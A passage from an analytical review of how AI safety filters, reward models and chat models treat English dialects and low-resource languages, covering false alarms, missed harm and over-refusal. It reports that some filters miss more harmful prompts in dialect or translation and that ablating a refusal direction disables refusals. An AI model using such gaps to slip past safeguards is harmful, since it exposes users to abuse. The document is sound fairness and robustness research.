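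It is less clear that Singlish was the reason. All 2,201 Singlish prompts used the same template, so the standard error covers the choice of Wikipedia sentences but not the choice of template. The Singlish template has the instruction "You write one short sentence answer", while the plain version uses the word "response". Gemma usually failed by asking for the full prompt, and a more direct order to write something could have made this less common in any dialect. This is plausible because Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that a small change to the instruction removed nearly all of Gemma 2's refusals.

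The template is also a weak example of Singlish. Haq and Saldías describe it as using the particle "lah" and dropping the subject "I", but the published version has "leh" and keeps the "I". They also count "one" as a Singlish feature, although here it is the number in "one short sentence". A better test would use many instructions written by Singaporeans, each paired with a neutral, equally direct paraphrase in SAE.

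Haq and Saldías also measured the tone of the completed answers. They used a classifier to estimate the probability that each answer expressed a negative view of the people in it, then subtracted the score of the original Wikipedia text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.006 higher in AAE than in plain SAE, and 0.016 higher in Singlish. These shifts are about 1.5 and 4 standard errors, by a rough calculation from the published variance, so the Singlish shift is probably real but the AAE shift may not be. A user would be unlikely to notice either. The earlier caution about templates also applies here.

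The paper describes a larger loss of "sanitization" on politics and religion, where the scores rose by 0.027 and 0.025. These figures again compare instructions that include a statement with all those that don't, including plain SAE, so the increases cannot be attributed to dialect.

One of the paper's main examples, which concerns a sentence about a former US congressman who went to prison, has a similar problem. Haq and Saldías quote "convicted of corruption charges" as an example of the blunter answers that dialect users receive, but in their appendix that phrase comes from Qwen's answer to the plain SAE instruction. Gemma's answer to the Singlish instruction was the mildest of all and mentioned only the congressman's father and his years in Congress.

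The claim that dialect brings more accurate answers holds only for Singlish. Accuracy was measured by how close each answer was in meaning to the Wikipedia text, where 1 is a perfect match and typical scores were near 0.9. Singlish scored 0.007 higher than plain SAE, and AAE scored 0.003 lower. Similarity to Wikipedia is also a loose measure of accuracy, because an unfinished sentence can have many correct endings.

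## Separate safety filters: what they flag and what they miss

A safety filter can fail speakers of a dialect by flagging harmless text, which blocks a post or an answer for no good reason, or by missing harmful text, which leaves abuse or dangerous material in place. Most filters score each text and flag it if the score passes a threshold. If a dialect raises all scores, the filter flags more harmless text but also catches more harmful text. If it lowers all scores, the filter flags less of each. A dialect can also make the scores worse at separating harmful from harmless text, and then both errors can become more common. Even without that problem, speakers of one dialect can face both errors, because one product may use a filter that flags too much of their text while another uses a filter that flags too little.

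### Hate-speech classifiers and African American English

The concern dates from 2019, when two groups of researchers tested classifiers for hate speech and abuse on Twitter. Tweets carry no label for dialect, so both groups identified AAE with a 2016 model by Blodgett and colleagues. Blodgett and colleagues had taken 59.2 million tweets with known locations and matched each one to the racial make-up of its census area, typically home to 600 to 3,000 people. From this data, the model learned which words were typical of which areas, and could then estimate how much of a tweet's language was typical of Black neighbourhoods. The model used only single words, so Blodgett and colleagues could use grammar as a check. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as common among users whose language the model linked to Black neighbourhoods as among those whose language it linked to white ones.

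In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues trained a classifier on each of two widely used datasets of tweets that paid annotators had labelled. The 2017 dataset has about 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The 2018 dataset has about 100,000 labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The table shows the classifiers' errors on test tweets.

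| Training data and error | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| 2017: classed as offensive, but not labelled offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 2017: classed as harmless, but labelled offensive or hateful | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 2018: classed as abusive, but not labelled abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 2018: classed as harmless, but labelled abusive, hateful or spam | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Both classifiers raised at least five times as many false alarms in AAE as in white-aligned English, where they missed a larger share of the tweets they should have flagged. This difference is not visible in overall accuracy. The classifier trained on the 2017 data was correct for 94.3% of AAE tweets and 87.5% of white-aligned ones, probably because annotators had labelled most of the AAE tweets offensive, so calling nearly all of them offensive was usually right.

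These error rates are accurate only if the annotators' labels are correct. If the annotators wrongly labelled some harmless AAE tweets as offensive, the true rate of false alarms would be even higher.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets by 374 Black and 3,184 white people who had stated their race in a survey. The classifier trained on the 2017 data labelled 20.0% of the Black users' tweets and 13.5% of the white users' tweets as offensive. This gap is smaller than the one between AAE and white-aligned tweets, as expected, since many Black Americans tweet in standard English. The comparison is useful because it does not depend on guessing dialect from words.

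Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simpler classifiers on five datasets. They ran them on 1.1 million tweets by users whose language was mostly like African American English (AAE) and 14.5 million by users whose language was mostly white-aligned. In nine of 11 comparisons, the classifiers flagged the AAE-like tweets significantly more often, usually at 1.4 to 2.7 times the rate. One of the remaining comparisons showed no difference, and the other went the opposite way, for a category that the classifier almost never used.

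These millions of tweets had no human labels, so the study could not measure how many of the flags were wrong. The AAE-like tweets may have been flagged more often because they contained more swearing. Davidson and colleagues tested this with two words that AAE speakers often use without hostility, "bitch" and the n-word spelled with a final "a". Among tweets containing the same word, most gaps shrank and a few reversed.

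The two words explain only part of the overall gap. The classifier with the largest gap flagged 22.2% of the AAE-like tweets as hateful or offensive, compared with 8.4% of the white-aligned ones. It flagged nearly every tweet containing either word, but the words appeared in at most 4% of the AAE-like tweets and 0.7% of the white-aligned ones, so they account for about 3 of the 13.8 percentage points. Other swear words might account for more. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the model that identified AAE may have relied on the same words that the classifiers had learned to flag.

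### How the labels produced the gap

A classifier learns to reproduce its training labels, and in both datasets that Sap and colleagues used, those labels were correlated with dialect. The correlation between a tweet's estimated probability of being in African American English (AAE) and its label was 0.42 for "offensive" in the 2017 data and 0.35 for "abusive" in the 2018 data.

Part of this link comes from how researchers collected the tweets. The 2017 dataset began with a search for terms from a crowdsourced list of hate speech. Some of the terms are common in AAE, so the search returned too many AAE tweets, many of them containing words that annotators considered offensive. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) identified two topics in the 2018 data that were especially common in abusive tweets, one of which was strongly associated with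 AAE.

The other part comes from the annotators, who saw a tweet's text without knowing who had written it or to whom. Sap and colleagues tested how much this mattered by having new annotators label 1,351 tweets, with five labels per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was prompted to consider the author's likely race. When annotators saw only the text of an AAE tweet, they said 42.5% of the time that it could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% with information about dialect and 30.1% with the prompt about race.

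This experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know, but it doesn't show which labels are right. Three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have given milder answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. When annotators were asked whether the tweet offended them personally, information about dialect made no significant difference to their answers, but the prompt about race did.

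The disparity persisted even when experts labelled the training data. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled one of the five datasets that Davidson and colleagues used, and the classifier trained on it still flagged AAE-like tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

Commercial tools had learned similar associations. Sap and colleagues gave two sentences with the same meaning to Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's sister company Jigsaw. It scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday", which is neutral in African American English (AAE), at 95%.

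### Language models as judges of toxicity

The classifiers of 2019 relied heavily on individual words. A language model might do better, since it can use context. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* tested three small open models on statements about social groups. People had rated each statement's toxicity from 1 to 5, and the researchers used Multi-VALUE, the rule-based converter, to produce versions in ten English dialects. The models rated every version, and the researchers grouped the ratings into three levels to compare them with the human ratings. The table shows how often two of the models chose the same level as people did.

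| Version of the statements | Aya-23 | Mistral NeMo |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 61.2% | 63.5% |
| Chicano English | 60.8% | 61.6% |
| Nigerian English | 59.8% | 60.3% |
| Singlish | 59.1% | 58.3% |
| Indian English | 57.9% | 58.9% |
| AAE | 57.1% | 59.4% |

Both models were 0.4 to 5.2 points less accurate in each of the ten dialects than in standard English. But dialect was the smaller problem, because even in standard English the models' output didn't match people's judgements for more than a third of the statements.

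The researchers measure the effect of dialect with a consistency score, which is 100% minus the average difference in accuracy between the standard form and each dialect. In English, the three models scored between 96% and 98%. Because the score compares overall accuracy, a model can score highly even if it changes many of its verdicts. For example, a model could judge 60% of the statements correctly in every version, but the 40% it got wrong in each dialect could be entirely different from the 40% it got wrong in the standard form. Its verdict would then change on 80% of the statements, but its consistency would still be 100%.

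Accuracy also combines false positives and false negatives, so it is unclear whether the models rated dialect as more toxic or less. The conversion rules change grammar but not vocabulary, so the test leaves out the swear words and reclaimed slurs that contributed to the 2019 results. The test does suggest that grammar alone has a modest effect.

### Filters tested on Singlish

Singlish differs from standard English in vocabulary as well as grammar, which makes it a harder test. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built RabakBench, a benchmark of 1,341 Singlish texts. Some are comments from Singaporean web forums, and some are comments that the researchers adapted into requests. The researchers used one language model to generate the rest, aiming for texts that existing filters would misjudge, and a second model to suggest improvements. A human reviewer removed texts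 that made no sense or did not fit local usage.

Language models also supplied the labels, with a majority vote of three models deciding each one. The researchers chose the three models that agreed best with six people fluent in Singlish, who had labelled 50 examples. Each model's agreement with the human consensus was between 0.68 and 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is good agreement, though it leaves a fair number of disputed labels.

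Chua and colleagues tested five commercial filters and eight open ones. They report F1, which combines the share of harmful texts that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Scores for detecting any kind of harm in Singlish included 37.8 out of 100 for Perspective, 54.8 for Meta's LlamaGuard 3, 66.5 for Amazon's Bedrock, 78.9 for WildGuard and 81.7 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The next table gives scores by category, with the commercial filters first. WildGuard does not sort harms into categories. The self-harm column covers suicidal thoughts, except that Azure's score is for acts of self-harm.

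| Filter | Discrimination | Insults | Violence | Self-harm | Illegal activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 71.2 | 29.8 | 56.2 | 27.2 | 28.5 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 24.4 | 44.0 | 65.2 | 58.1 | 1.6 |
| Google Model Armor | 56.0 | 40.7 | – | – | 21.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 48.5 | 51.7 | 57.9 | 64.8 | 14.1 |
| Perspective | 16.1 | 37.8 | 45.2 | – | – |
| DuoGuard | 32.3 | – | 22.8 | 19.8 | 20.5 |
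| LlamaGuard 3 | 57.7 | 1.3 | 59.5 | 68.6 | 40.8 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 49.9 | 3.1 | 25.7 | 54.9 | 33.9 |
| PolyGuard | 47.1 | 1.9 | 46.7 | 40.9 | 37.5 |
| ShieldGemma | 52.3 | 2.5 | – | – | 12.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 36.1 | 40.1 | 59.4 | 55.0 | 38.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 60.1 | 68.0 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 35.5 |

Many of the low scores come mostly from differences in how the filters define harm, rather than from Singlish. Chua and colleagues had to match each filter's categories to their own. LlamaGuard has no category for insults, so they used its defamation category, which probably explains its score of 1.3. gpt-oss-safeguard accepts a written policy, so they gave it RabakBench's own definitions.

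The overall scores are also hard to interpret because about 77% of the texts are unsafe. A filter that flagged everything would catch all the harm, and about 77% of its flags would be correct. Its F1 would be about 87, higher than any of the overall scores above. The researchers report no separate false-alarm rate, so a high score does not show that a filter treats harmless Singlish fairly. The way they collected the texts also puts some filters at a disadvantage, because the adversarial texts targeted five filters, four of which (Bedrock, Azure, OpenAI Moderation and LlamaGuard 3) were among the 13 tested.

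RabakBench has no standard English version, so it is hard to tell how much Singlish itself lowers a filter's score. RabakBench reports that WildGuard's score fell from 86.1 on standard English benchmarks to 47.3 on its own benchmark. But 47.3 is an average over four languages, and it is low mainly because of WildGuard's scores of 39.0 in Malay and 2.3 in Tamil. Its Singlish score was only about 7 points below its score on the English benchmarks, which used different texts and definitions of harm.

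The closest thing to a matched comparison is with Chinese, because a model translated every Singlish text into Chinese. DuoGuard scored 58.2 on the Chinese translations and 42.3 on the Singlish originals, and Perspective scored 50.5 and 37.8. Singlish was apparently harder for these two filters than a different language. But the translation may have replaced obscure slang with plainer words, and LlamaGuard 4 and WildGuard did better on the Singlish originals.

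Chua and colleagues also argue that filters flag harmless Singlish. They describe "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is Singapore's metro) as a common way to express frustration, and most filters flagged it as a serious risk of self-harm. However, the paper's own labelling instructions give almost the same phrase, said after failing an exam, as an example of suicidal thoughts. The instructions also class swearing about a long queue as socially unacceptable and therefore unsafe, so a filter that correctly ignored such a complaint would be marked down for missing harm. As in the Twitter datasets, the labels may penalise casual speech that its speakers consider normal.

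### Filters for image generators

Unlike RabakBench, Kim and colleagues' audit used the same prompts in SAE and in dialect, and reported results separately for harmful and harmless text. It used GPT-5.4's rewrites in five dialects and covered 2,216 harmful prompts and 2,400 harmless ones about subjects such as food, animals and landscapes.

The table gives the share of prompts that each of three text filters flagged. NSFW-T is a small open classifier, LatentGuard compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts, and the third is OpenAI's moderation filter.

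| Filter and prompts | SAE | AAE | Chicano | Singlish | Indian | Jamaican |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, harmful | 71.6% | 88.1% | 76.1% | 74.1% | 69.4% | 73.2% |
| NSFW-T, harmless | 15.6% | 32.4% | 43.8% | 21.3% | 15.7% | 8.0% |
| LatentGuard, harmful | 37.3% | 52.4% | 45.2% | 41.9% | 34.6% | 41.7% |
| LatentGuard, harmless | 3.8% | 8.1% | 2.8% | 8.6% | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| OpenAI, harmful | 30.0% | 26.9% | 28.2% | 28.5% | 29.8% | 25.4% |
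| OpenAI, harmless | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Different filters can make opposite errors on the same dialect. NSFW-T flagged twice as many harmless prompts in African American English (AAE) as in Standard American English (SAE), while OpenAI's filter missed more harmful prompts in AAE than in SAE. No single filter showed a statistically significant increase in both errors for the same dialect.

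Writing prompts in AAE raised the share that NSFW-T flagged by about 17 percentage points, for harmful and harmless prompts alike. The filter still distinguished between the two about as well. It failed more seriously on Chicano English, where false alarms rose by 28 points and correct flags by only 5. In Jamaican English, correct flags rose and false alarms fell.

LatentGuard catches 52% of harmful prompts in AAE and 37% in SAE. Kim and colleagues describe this as "over-flagging", but the higher rate is better because the filter is meant to flag harmful prompts. AAE speakers are worse off because false alarms rise from 3.8% in SAE to 8.1% in AAE.

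### Dialect or unfamiliar text

To test whether the filters reacted to dialect itself, Kim and colleagues subtracted the effect of typos that changed the SAE prompts about as much as the dialects did. For NSFW-T and harmless prompts, typos changed the rate of false alarms by less than half a point, so they explain almost none of the 17-point rise in AAE or the 28-point rise in Chicano English.

Typos noticeably affected the other two filters, although the researchers describe the effect as negligible in general. In the AAE comparison, typos accounted for 3.1 points of the 4.3-point rise in LatentGuard's false alarms. For OpenAI's filter, they accounted for 2.8 points of the 4.6-point fall in detection in Jamaican English and 1.2 points of the 3.1-point fall in AAE, though typos in key words make these figures less reliable.

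Even where typos have no effect, casual style rather than dialect may explain the difference in scores. NSFW-T scored one prompt, about a little girl at a dinner table with pizza, 0.07 in SAE and 0.90 in Chicano English. The Chicano English version begins "lil girl sittin at the dinner table", which is casual but not specific to that dialect. The study has no casual SAE version to compare it with.

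The Chicano results also need the most caution because they showed the largest effect and had the weakest evidence that the prompts kept their meaning. On a scale where 1 is identical, the harmless Chicano prompts had an average similarity of 0.61 to their originals, compared with 0.56 for two different SAE prompts on the same subject. But images generated from both versions of a prompt were much more alike than images from different prompts, so most of the content seems to have survived.

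Kim and colleagues see the small effects in Indian English as evidence that the filters penalise marginalised dialects rather than unfamiliar grammar. However, the harmful prompts barely changed when put into Indian English (average similarity 0.97), so one would expect a small effect. The argument is stronger for the harmless prompts, which changed about as much in Indian English as in Singlish.

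### After the text filter

Without safeguards, Stable Diffusion 1.4, the image generator in the study, produced about equally harmful images from SAE and dialect prompts. Two image classifiers scored the images, and no dialect changed the average score by more than 2 points out of 100. So if a harmful dialect prompt gets past the filter, the dialect does little to make the image less harmful.

The researchers also tested two safeguards that work inside the generator. PromptGuard adds a learned safety instruction to the model's internal representation of the prompt. It made 20% of the images for harmless SAE prompts drift noticeably from the request, compared with 40% to 50% for the five dialects. The rate for Indian English was 40%, even though NSFW-T had treated it like SAE. The measure is rough, because an image can also drift when its quality or layout changes. The other safeguard, Safe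 Latent Diffusion, steers the image away from harmful content as it forms. It made fewer than 1% of the images for harmless prompts drift, in SAE or any dialect.

Kim and colleagues attribute the false alarms to training data that is almost entirely in Standard American English. Retraining NSFW-T on a balanced mix of dialects removed the gap on their test prompts.

### From image prompts to chat

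The sizes of these effects probably do not carry over to chat. LatentGuard was built for image prompts, which describe a scene, often as a string of keywords about lighting and lenses, while chat messages ask questions or describe problems. NSFW-T is a poor filter even in SAE, where it flagged nearly one in six harmless prompts. A company running a large chatbot would be unlikely to accept that error rate.

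OpenAI's moderation filter is the most relevant of the three because developers also use it to screen chat. Its false-alarm rate was at most 0.3% in every dialect. That is reassuring, but prompts about pizza and landscapes are an easier test than harmless chat messages that contain swearing or mention drugs, weapons or suicide would be.

The gap in detection between SAE and AAE may be somewhat larger in chat than the measured 3 points. About 36% of the harmful prompts concern logos, cartoon characters, political figures or political metaphors, most of which OpenAI's filter isn't designed to catch. If it flagged none of these in either variety, it would have detected about 47% of the remaining prompts in SAE and 42% in AAE, a difference of 5 points. The filter also detected a smaller share of harmful prompts in Bavarian than in standard German (24.1% compared with 31.9%) and in Egyptian than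 in standard Arabic (25.2% compared with 27.7%). Because the gap appears in three languages, it is more plausible that the filter would also miss more harmful text in dialect in chat, though all these prompts were machine-translated descriptions for images.

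## Why safety training might not carry over to every variety

A chat model goes through several stages of training, and each could introduce differences between dialects. The usual explanation for these differences is that the training data contains too little dialect. The table lists six explanations, several of which could be true at once, and the errors we would expect from each. Much of the evidence comes from comparisons between languages, where any effect is probably larger than between varieties of English.

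| Explanation | Harmful requests in dialect | Harmless requests in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| The training data contains little dialect | Fewer refusals | No clear direction |
| The reward model misjudges dialect | Errors in both directions | Errors in both directions |
| Refusal depends on particular words | Fewer refusals if dialect replaces those words | Fewer false refusals if dialect replaces those words |
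| The model misunderstands the request | Fewer refusals, more off-target answers | More off-target answers |
| The internal signal for refusal is weaker | Fewer refusals, mainly of borderline requests | Fewer or more false refusals |
| The model has learned to treat the dialect differently | Depends on what it learned | Depends on what it learned |

### Scarce training text

A model that saw little AAE in pretraining may represent AAE requests less precisely, so it may not connect them with similar SAE requests that it later learns to refuse.

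*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) measured the amount of AAE in 12 public collections of pretraining text, using the 2016 model by Blodgett and colleagues to identify it. By this measure, AAE made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents. The share was even lower, 0.0009%, in a collection that keeps only educational text.

Much of the text that the model identified as AAE was not really AAE. Three AAE speakers with training in linguistics checked 1,054 of the texts from one collection, C4. They found features of AAE in 45% of the texts that the model had rated 50% to 60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23% of those it had rated above 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or artists' names. Even among the texts with AAE features, the speakers thought about half were probably not written by a native speaker, and most of that half looked machine-written.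 The model learned from tweets, so it probably misses some AAE too, and the true share is uncertain.

Filtering causes part of the shortage. C4's developers removed pages that contained words from a block list. Counts by Deas and colleagues imply that this step removed 37% of the AAE documents but about 8% of all documents. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters, which score pages for language, toxicity or quality, and 13 of them were more likely to remove AAE than white-aligned English.

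A tiny share of a huge collection can still be a lot of text. Dolma, for example, has about 3 million documents that the model classed as AAE. AAE also shares most of its words and grammar with SAE, so a model learns much of what it needs from SAE. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that Swahili makes up about 0.01% of Common Crawl, the web archive behind most of these collections. That share is within the range for AAE, but a model can learn very little Swahili from reading English, so the shortage should matter much less for AAE than for Swahili.

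The evidence that refusals weaken when training text is scarce comes from languages other than English. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful requests into 13 languages. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of them in English, 3.5% in German and 82.9% in Yoruba. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that the effects of training on safety data in well-resourced languages did not carry over reliably to other languages unless the training also included text in those other languages.

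But some models are least safe in English, for which they have the most data. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested models from five companies in ten languages. They used 61 configurations, each a model with particular sampling settings, and 22 of these gave the most harmful answers in English. The 22 represent far fewer separate models, and include all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok and all four of DeepSeek. Scarce data cannot explain why any model would be safer in Bengali than in English.

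### Skewed rewards

Preference training could also introduce a difference, because the reward model may be worse at judging responses in dialect. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested this with 17 reward models and 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They converted the prompts and both responses into AAE, using rules for grammar and for spellings that reflect pronunciation. All 17 reward models chose the better response less often in AAE, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. This may be partly because the datasets used to train reward models contained little AAE.

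The errors can make a model too permissive or too cautious. When a user asked for a partner's phone PIN, one reward model's top-ranked response was a refusal in SAE, but in AAE it was an answer that gave a PIN. When a user asked where to have a sick dog put down, another reward model's top-ranked response was sympathetic advice in SAE and a flat refusal in AAE. These are single examples, so they cannot show which error is more common.

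In the second example, the user's question was the same in both versions, and only the responses were in AAE. Chatbots usually answer in SAE, whatever dialect the user writes in. A more relevant test would pair an AAE request with two SAE responses and check whether the reward model still prefers the safer one.

Machine conversion may also exaggerate the bias. All 17 reward models scored SAE responses higher than their converted AAE versions. But when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored SAE higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no significant difference. AAE-speaking students rated text produced by the pronunciation rules as only moderately natural, at 3 out of 5, and reward models may penalise unnatural text in any dialect. However, most of the human-written texts were tweets without a prompt, so that test was unlike a reward model's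 normal task.

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) looked for dialect bias at every stage from tokeniser to finished model. Yang gave ten reward models 1,200 reasoning problems in SAE and AAE, each with the same correct answer, and subtracted the AAE score from the SAE score. The average gap was +0.43 for programming problems, +0.04 for maths, −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning. The maths gap was not significant, and even the largest gap was small compared with the variation between problems. The reward models therefore did not penalise AAE consistently.

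Yang also had the reward models score single tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Some tokens appeared only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", and others only in SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The dialect tokens scored 0.55 points higher on average, which is evidence against the idea that reward models simply penalise dialect words. It is weak evidence that they favour them, since "Calculate" would be a strange answer for reasons unrelated to dialect.

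Neither result shows that the reward stage would make a model refuse differently. Preference training depends on how the reward model ranks responses to the same prompt. If it takes 0.43 points off every response to an AAE prompt, the difference between any two scores stays the same, and so does the estimated preference. The loss of accuracy that Mire and colleagues found is more serious because it changes which response scores higher. But it can only affect training on AAE prompts, so it has little direct influence if developers use hardly any.

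Yang measured how training on each text would adjust a model's parameters during pretraining. On a scale where 1 means identical adjustments, AAE and SAE versions of the same problem scored 0.35, while unrelated SAE problems scored 0.57. Yang concludes that changing the dialect disrupts learning more than changing the subject. However, a model in pretraining learns to predict the exact wording, so different wording leads to different adjustments. In safety training, the model usually learns to predict only the response, and the same refusal could follow either version, so the adjustments might be much more alike.

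### Reliance on particular words

The harmful requests used in safety training also contain harmless wording, such as "Can you help me" or "create a video". Training a model to refuse these requests may teach it to associate the harmless wording with refusal too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call such wording "refusal triggers" in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. If a dialect uses different wording in place of the triggers, the model will probably refuse less often, whether or not the request is harmful.

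Xue and colleagues removed the harmful part of each training request, then asked a language model to reword the resulting harmless requests in three steps, each further from the original. They took a version of Llama 3 without its original safety training and gave it new safety training that included both harmful and harmless requests. The table shows how often this model refused the harmless requests they had created.

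| Harmless request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Close to the original training request | 71.4% |
| Light paraphrase | 70.6% |
| Paraphrase with some details removed | 64.3% |
| General version with objects and actions removed | 45.4% |

Before this training, the model refused only 3.6% of the requests in the first row. The training taught it to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, but a light paraphrase made almost no difference. Changing the dialect of a request usually keeps its objects and actions, so the effect should be closer to that of a light paraphrase than to that of the general version. Slang that replaces the key nouns and verbs might have a larger effect. The model was small and refused far more than a commercial chatbot would, so the percentages mean little outside this experiment.

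The triggers also seem to work through similarity in meaning, not just matching words. When Xue and colleagues tested Llama 2 on a separate set of harmless requests, the ones it refused were closer to the triggers in the model's internal representation than the ones it answered. Changing the spelling or grammar would not necessarily move a request away from a trigger. In Yang's tests, a text encoder gave tweets in AAE and their SAE translations a similarity score of 0.92, compared with about 0.41 for unrelated texts.

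GPT-5.2's refusals seem to depend partly on particular words, since, as noted earlier, it refused some neutral prompts in English but none in Swahili. The surrounding sentence mattered too, because the model refused 17.8% of the English prompts about a "Black person" and answered the rest. The Swahili prompts were machine-translated, and native speakers found errors, including mistranslated names of groups, so some prompts may have lacked a clear equivalent of the English term.

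GPT-5.2's refusals of harmful requests do carry over to Swahili. *TukaBench* includes 100 harmful requests in English and careful Swahili translations of them. According to its automated judge, GPT-5.2 refused 99 in English and all 100 in Swahili. Together, the two tests suggest that the model recognises harmful requests in both languages but is needlessly cautious about some English wording. AAE and Singlish speakers also use the words "Black person", so a change of dialect might not remove even this extra caution.

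Trigger words could also make models refuse more requests written in dialect. If words common in AAE appear mostly in harmful training examples, a model could learn to treat them as signs of harm, as the hate-speech classifiers of 2019 did. Developers rarely publish the safety data for current chat models, so it is unknown whether the data has this flaw.

### Failure to understand the request

A model that does not understand a harmful request cannot refuse it for the right reason or help with it effectively. *TukaBench* separates these cases by sorting answers into harmful, refused and off-target. The table compares English with the average for six African languages.

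| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Off-target, English | Off-target, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 15.8% | 17.2% | 78.1% | 62.7% | 6.1% | 20.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% | 38.1% | 56.3% | 17.8% | 3.8% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 90.7% | 83.1% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
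| Grok 4 | 23.1% | 9.0% | 72.1% | 78.7% | 4.8% | 12.3% |

On average, refusals fell by 15.4 points, but harmful answers rose by only 1.4. Off-target answers made up the rest. Counting only harmful answers would make the models look about as safe in the African languages as in English.

Poor comprehension can make a model look safer than it is. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers slightly less often in the African languages than in English because it so often failed to understand the requests. Among on-target answers, the harmful share was 41% in English and 68% in the African languages.

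Better comprehension can make a model look less safe. On one set of Amharic requests, Grok 3 gave off-target answers 50% of the time and harmful ones 13%. The newer Grok 4.3 gave off-target answers 27% of the time and harmful ones 18%.

These figures depend on an automated judge, which agreed with the majority of native speakers on only 65% of a sample of answers. Agreement ranged from 80% in Swahili to 57% in Amharic. The judge may confuse the three types of answer more often in some languages than in others, so small differences between languages are unreliable.

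When a model gives fewer harmful answers outside English, misunderstanding is not always the reason. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Grok models gave harmful answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Another model checked Grok's answers for signs of incomprehension and found them in only 2.2%. Correcting for these changed the rate of harmful answers by less than one percentage point. Similarly, in *TukaBench*, Grok 4's refusal rate rose from 72% in English to 79% in the African languages. One possible reason is that training against needless refusals is also mostly in English and carries over imperfectly, which would leave a model more cautious in other languages.

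Misunderstanding is a much smaller problem in English dialects. On Yang's reasoning problems, GPT-5.5 answered 91.1% correctly in SAE and 88.0% in AAE when it reasoned step by step. Misunderstanding on that scale could change refusal rates by a few points at most. It also cannot easily explain why GPT-4o's fulfilment rate rose on SORRY-Bench, because off-target answers count as refusals there, so misunderstanding would have lowered the rate. However, a model could interpret a request correctly but miss the sign of harm, for example by recognising that a slang word refers to a drug but not that the drug is illegal.

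### How models represent refusal

Researchers can also look inside a model for the signal that leads it to refuse. They work with activations, the lists of numbers that represent a token at each stage of processing. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for a set of harmful requests and for a set of harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other:

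r = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

The result, r, is the refusal direction. When the researchers removed the part of each activation that lay along r, chat models lost most of their ability to refuse. When they added r to the activations for harmless requests, the models refused those too.

A request's position along r works roughly like a safety filter's score, and the model refuses if the score is high enough. As with a filter, a dialect could lower all the scores, which would mainly affect borderline requests, or it could make harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart.

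Wang and colleagues found that the refusal direction carries over well between many languages. Removing the English direction also disabled refusals in other languages. Removing directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai had a similar effect, raising compliance to around 90% or more in every language where the model had previously refused reliably. The directions were roughly parallel, so these models seem to use much the same signal to refuse in each language.

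Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to how poorly a model separates harmful from harmless requests. They measured this with a score that is higher when the two groups form distinct clusters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. But the results for Yoruba fit this explanation poorly. Its score was 0.32, higher than German's, yet the model complied with 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

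A follow-up by Ivanova (2026), *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found limits to this transfer when it tested Qwen2.5-14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The Belarusian direction worked almost as well in English as the English direction. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no reliable effect in any language, probably because the model refused so rarely in those languages that there was little signal to extract. Adding the English direction reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

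No published study appears to have compared refusal directions between varieties of English. Since the direction carries over from English to Thai, it almost certainly carries over from SAE to AAE or Singlish, so a model probably has the means to refuse in dialect. But a shared direction does not guarantee equal refusal rates. In Belarusian, the English direction controlled refusals almost completely, yet the model still complied five times as often as in English. A milder form of this problem could occur in dialect if the model recognises harmful requests but gives them slightly lower scores.

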